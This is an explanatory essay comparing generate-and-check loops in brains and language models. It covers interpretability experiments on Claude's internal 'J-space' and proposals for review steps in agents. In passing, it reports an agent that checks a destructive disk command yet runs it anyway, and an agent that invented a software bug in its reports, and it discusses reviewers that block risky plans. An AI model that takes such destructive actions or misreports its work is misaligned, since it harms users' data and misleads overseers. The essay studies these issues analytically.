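| Part | In accounts of the brain | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| What proposes | Sequences of places in the hippocampus, plans in the cortex, words that start to become active | Sampled answers, attempts in a reasoning trace, features for possible rhymes |
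| What simulates | The hippocampus for routes, the cerebellum for movements | Separate simulators, predictions in the trace, no clear case in the activations |
| What scores | The basal ganglia, learned assessors, or a monitor for conflict between words | Tests and trained scorers, written verdicts, attention heads that compare a result with a target |
| How the result returns | Through circuits that feed back to earlier areas | Through outside software, later tokens and stored activations |

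Of the four parts, the generators are the most alike in brains and language models. A rat's hippocampus represents the two arms of a maze in turn, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. Researchers have not observed a part that scores the alternatives in either case. The simulators differ more, since nobody has found a language model silently predicting how a whole answer would turn out. But the brain column combines studies of rats, reaching movements and speech, and no experiment has shown all four parts working together in one brain.

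### Results that only move up the layers

In the brain, later areas send signals back to earlier ones, so activity can pass through the same circuits many times before a person acts. A standard transformer has no such loops. Each layer uses the output of the layers below it, at the current position and earlier ones, but can't use the output of a higher layer, even from an earlier position.

Suppose a network has 60 layers and needs 20 of them to propose and score a candidate. The first score can influence a second round in layers 21 to 40, and the second score can influence a third in layers 41 to 60. Spreading the work over many tokens doesn't allow a fourth round, because later tokens can use stored activations only in layers above the ones that produced them. To start again from the first layer, the model has to output one or more tokens that depend on the result and then read them as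 input. One token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, far less than the thousands of numbers in the activations can hold.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a network without loops can reproduce a recurrent one for as many steps as it has layers. Recurrent-depth models relax this limit by running the same layers repeatedly. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares the network's depth to time in the brain. Transformers also have an advantage over human working memory, which fades within seconds, because attention can retrieve stored activations from far back in the text.

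The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, agree that layers and successive tokens can partly replace recurrent loops. They still consider the lack of loops a key difference, because a transformer processes information only when it receives input, whereas a brain stays active even without a task. The lack of loops therefore limits how long a model can silently revise an answer, but the model can still check one.

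### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s, and Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop it. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel without awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the other processes. A person can then report this information, reason with it and use it to control actions.

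The workspace differs from an ordinary connection between brain areas in two ways. Its capacity is small, so possible contents compete to enter it, and entry is abrupt. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, activity either spreads widely and persists or dies away. Researchers call this transition ignition.

A workspace could let a generator pass a candidate to a simulator and a verifier. But a workspace alone is not a generate-and-check loop, because a single plan could enter it and control behaviour without competing with an alternative.

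### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude, mainly in Sonnet 4.5. People can usually put the contents of the workspace into words, so the researchers searched for activations that would make the model more likely to say a particular word at some point.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones. With h(ℓ, i) for the activations after layer ℓ at position i, it calculates

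J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, j) / ∂h(ℓ, i), for j ≥ i.

The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. If raising one number at layer ℓ by 0.01 raises a number at the final layer by 0.03 in one text and 0.01 in another, the effects per unit of change are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. Averaging shows what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, rather than its effect in one text. The model's usual output step then converts the result into a ranked list of words.

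Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the activations. The J-space is the set of patterns formed by combining a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations and has meaningful content only from about a third of the way through the layers onward.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses these patterns. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Replacing the "spider" pattern with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. To test whether the J-space had a special role, the researchers located the hidden concepts by another method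 and split each pattern into a part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they blocked the remainder's influence on the J-space, the 28% fell to 6%.

In another test, the model chose between A and B. The prompt reported that its last choice had made it happy or sad and told it to consider repeating that choice or switching. Before the model answered, only words for the appropriate strategy were strongly present in its J-space, although the prompt mentioned both strategies. Swapping the strategies there reversed the choice. This is good evidence that the model made a decision internally, but not that it compared the options, because a learned rule linking "sad" to "switch" would be enough to produce this result.

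### What the model can do without the J-space

The researchers suppressed the J-space by removing the ten most active word directions at every position across a range of layers. They left in place the directions for words the model was about to write, to disrupt its reasoning rather than its output.

Even the strongest suppression barely affected the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, find answers in a passage or judge whether a text was positive or negative. However, its summaries, translations and sonnets were worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and its accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell almost to zero. Its performance on school mathematics fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, as expected if the written reasoning can hold results that would otherwise have to stay in the J-space.

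The same information can be necessary for one task and not for another. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's processing of a question about a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. With the same swap, it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

In one experiment, inspired by a suggestion from Dehaene and Naccache, the model did something closer to rejecting a candidate answer. It read a passage that hinted at a concept, such as France, and had to name either that concept or a different one of the same kind. Removing the hinted concept from the early part of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name it when asked, but made the model about five times as likely to name it when told not to. The model therefore uses its representation of the forbidden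 answer to avoid giving it, much as speakers may hold back a taboo word. But it could be suppressing the word directly, without comparing it with other answers.

### "Damn" and "BUT"

Gurnee and colleagues also found signs that Claude monitors itself. They asked it to copy a sentence without thinking about a particular concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude copied the text perfectly, but the concept almost always appeared in the J-space. The word "damn" also appeared there in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the base model, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials, compared with 17% for the base model. Neither appeared when they asked Claude to think about the concept.

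The appearance of words such as "damn" when the model fails to suppress a forbidden concept looks like a verifier detecting the failure, but the researchers call that interpretation speculative. They did not show that the failure caused the words to appear. The instruction alone might have produced them, since people often describe trying and failing not to think about something. Suppression almost always failed, so there were too few successes to compare with the failures. A better test would remove the forbidden concept from the activations, leave the instruction in place, and check whether "damn" disappeared too.

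In another experiment, the researchers began Claude's reply with an option it had previously rejected, such as keeping food cheap instead of improving animal welfare. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, yet Claude defended the imposed choice in 88% of cases. When the imposed reply contained a factual error or attributed an implausible preference to another person, Claude defended it in only 3%. A conflict signal can therefore be present without changing the answer, just as the disk-space agent can check a command and run it anyway.

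### Limits of the evidence

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of its readings. It also lists words without showing how they relate. If "fake" and "report" appear together, the model may have classified its own report as fake, or it may be processing someone else's claim. Gurnee and colleagues also do not know what determines which information enters the J-space, and a well-practised check might bypass it.

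Anthropic published invited replies from outside researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the J-space makes information widely available, as their theory requires, but describe the signs of self-monitoring as preliminary. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that the model has a privileged set of representations, but think more evidence is needed that these form one connected stream. Whether they do matters for a generate-and-check loop, because the part that scores a candidate needs access to the part that proposes it.

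Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two junior researchers tried to repeat some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Tests of whether the model could report a concept and hold it in mind worked to some degree, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed. On questions with a hidden step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suggests that mistakes in the replication, easier questions or a weaker model could explain these differences. The general finding has some independent support, but the evidence for silent multi-step reasoning still comes mostly from Claude.

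### Similar functions, algorithms and mechanisms

Two systems can do the same job without working the same way. Kelvin's tide predictor and a computer program that predicts tides share a function. They also share an algorithm if both add up the same oscillations, but their physical mechanisms differ, because one uses pulleys and the other electronic circuits.

Most of the evidence comparing language models with brains concerns function. Both can report some information, hold it in mind and use it for several tasks. The J-space experiments also reveal part of the model's algorithm. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 at successively higher layers. But Nanda notes that the lens shows which values the model stores but not how it computes them. The experiment also does not establish that people calculate in the same way.

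In another experiment, researchers tested Claude for ignition, the abrupt transition seen in the brain. They gave it a mixture of two country names and gradually changed the proportions. Early layers reflected the mixture, while later layers settled sharply on one country. This resembles ignition in the brain, although different algorithms could produce similar behaviour.

The physical mechanisms are different. The theory attributes the brain's workspace mainly to neurons with long fibres and to recurrent circuits, whereas the J-space has no dedicated units and shares its activations with the rest of the model's processing. The brain and the model could still share an algorithm, because a transformer's layers could carry out successive steps of a loop.

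### Do models need separate assessors?

In Byrnes's account of the brain, separate assessors judge each thought. In an ordinary language model, the same network proposes an answer and judges it. The training objective shaped the network's parameters, but no separate part uses that objective to judge answers when the model responds. This difference is the basis for one argument that language models lack an important part of the loop.

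A single network can learn both to generate candidate answers and to check them, as the Countdown model and DeepSeekMath-V2's generator did, so checking does not require a separate part. Having a separate part also does not guarantee that a system checks. Leela has a separate output for judging positions but does not use it to compare moves in a single forward pass.

The stronger version of the argument relies on Byrnes's assessors being independent of the generator. They learn from what the body later does, so they can be corrected even if the generator keeps making the same mistake. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed during use, but tests or tool results can provide this outside correction without the model having to copy the brain's anatomy.

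### Thinking without a prompt

Gwern argues in *LLM Daydreaming* that models also don't learn from experience after training or think in the background. People sometimes have ideas unrelated to what they are doing, which Gwern links to the default mode network, a group of brain areas active when a person is not concentrating on a task.

As a remedy, he proposes a loop that runs without a user's question. Software picks two random items from memory, and a generator looks for a connection between them. A critic rates the result from 1 to 10 for each of novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good ideas go back into memory, where they can combine with others. A memory of 1,000 items has 499,500 possible pairs, and each new item adds at least 1,000 more.

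Most pairs will produce nothing useful. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is good, and the critic accepts 90% of good ideas and 1% of bad ones. Fewer than 1% of the stored ideas will be good, and the bad ones will become material for later combinations. Gwern recognises this danger and suggests an outside judge might have to review ideas before the system saves them. He also estimates that background thinking could cost up to 20 times as much as the work users request.

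One network could be both generator and critic, but learning both roles would not answer Gwern's objection, because he thinks language models lack a process that starts the loop and stores its results. His evidence is weaker than his description of the remedy. It comes largely from everyday experience, and he presents the loop as an illustration, not as an established account of the brain. He also cites the lack of major discoveries by language models, but systems such as Aletheia have since solved open research problems. People chose those problems, though, and daydreaming is meant to find questions that nobody has asked.

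### Adding a review step

Seth Herd, lead author on the proposer-predictor-actor-critic model, proposes a more limited addition in *Internal Independent Review for Language Model Agent Alignment* (2023). Software would make a separate call to a language model to review an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. For the disk-space agent, the review could check whether a command would destroy anything the user can't recover, and the software could block the command if the answer was yes.

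A reviewer that runs on the same model has the same limits as any self-check, although it can start without the reasoning that led to the plan, as Aletheia's verifier does. A different model or a test in a copy of the user's folders would give more independent evidence. The review also allows the verdict to reliably affect the action, which the silent "BUT" in Claude could not do.

Training might produce some of the same benefit inside one network. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks and trained it only on written reflections about principles such as honesty. They then tested it, without asking for any reflection, on summaries of work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but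 did not change the original model's score.

Learning what to say in a review therefore changed how the model acted when nobody asked for a review. This is evidence that reviewing and acting share representations, but the training may have made honest answers more likely from the start, without teaching the model to reject dishonest candidates. Herd's explicit review step has a practical advantage, because developers can record the plan and the verdict and measure how often the reviewer blocks good plans or approves bad ones.
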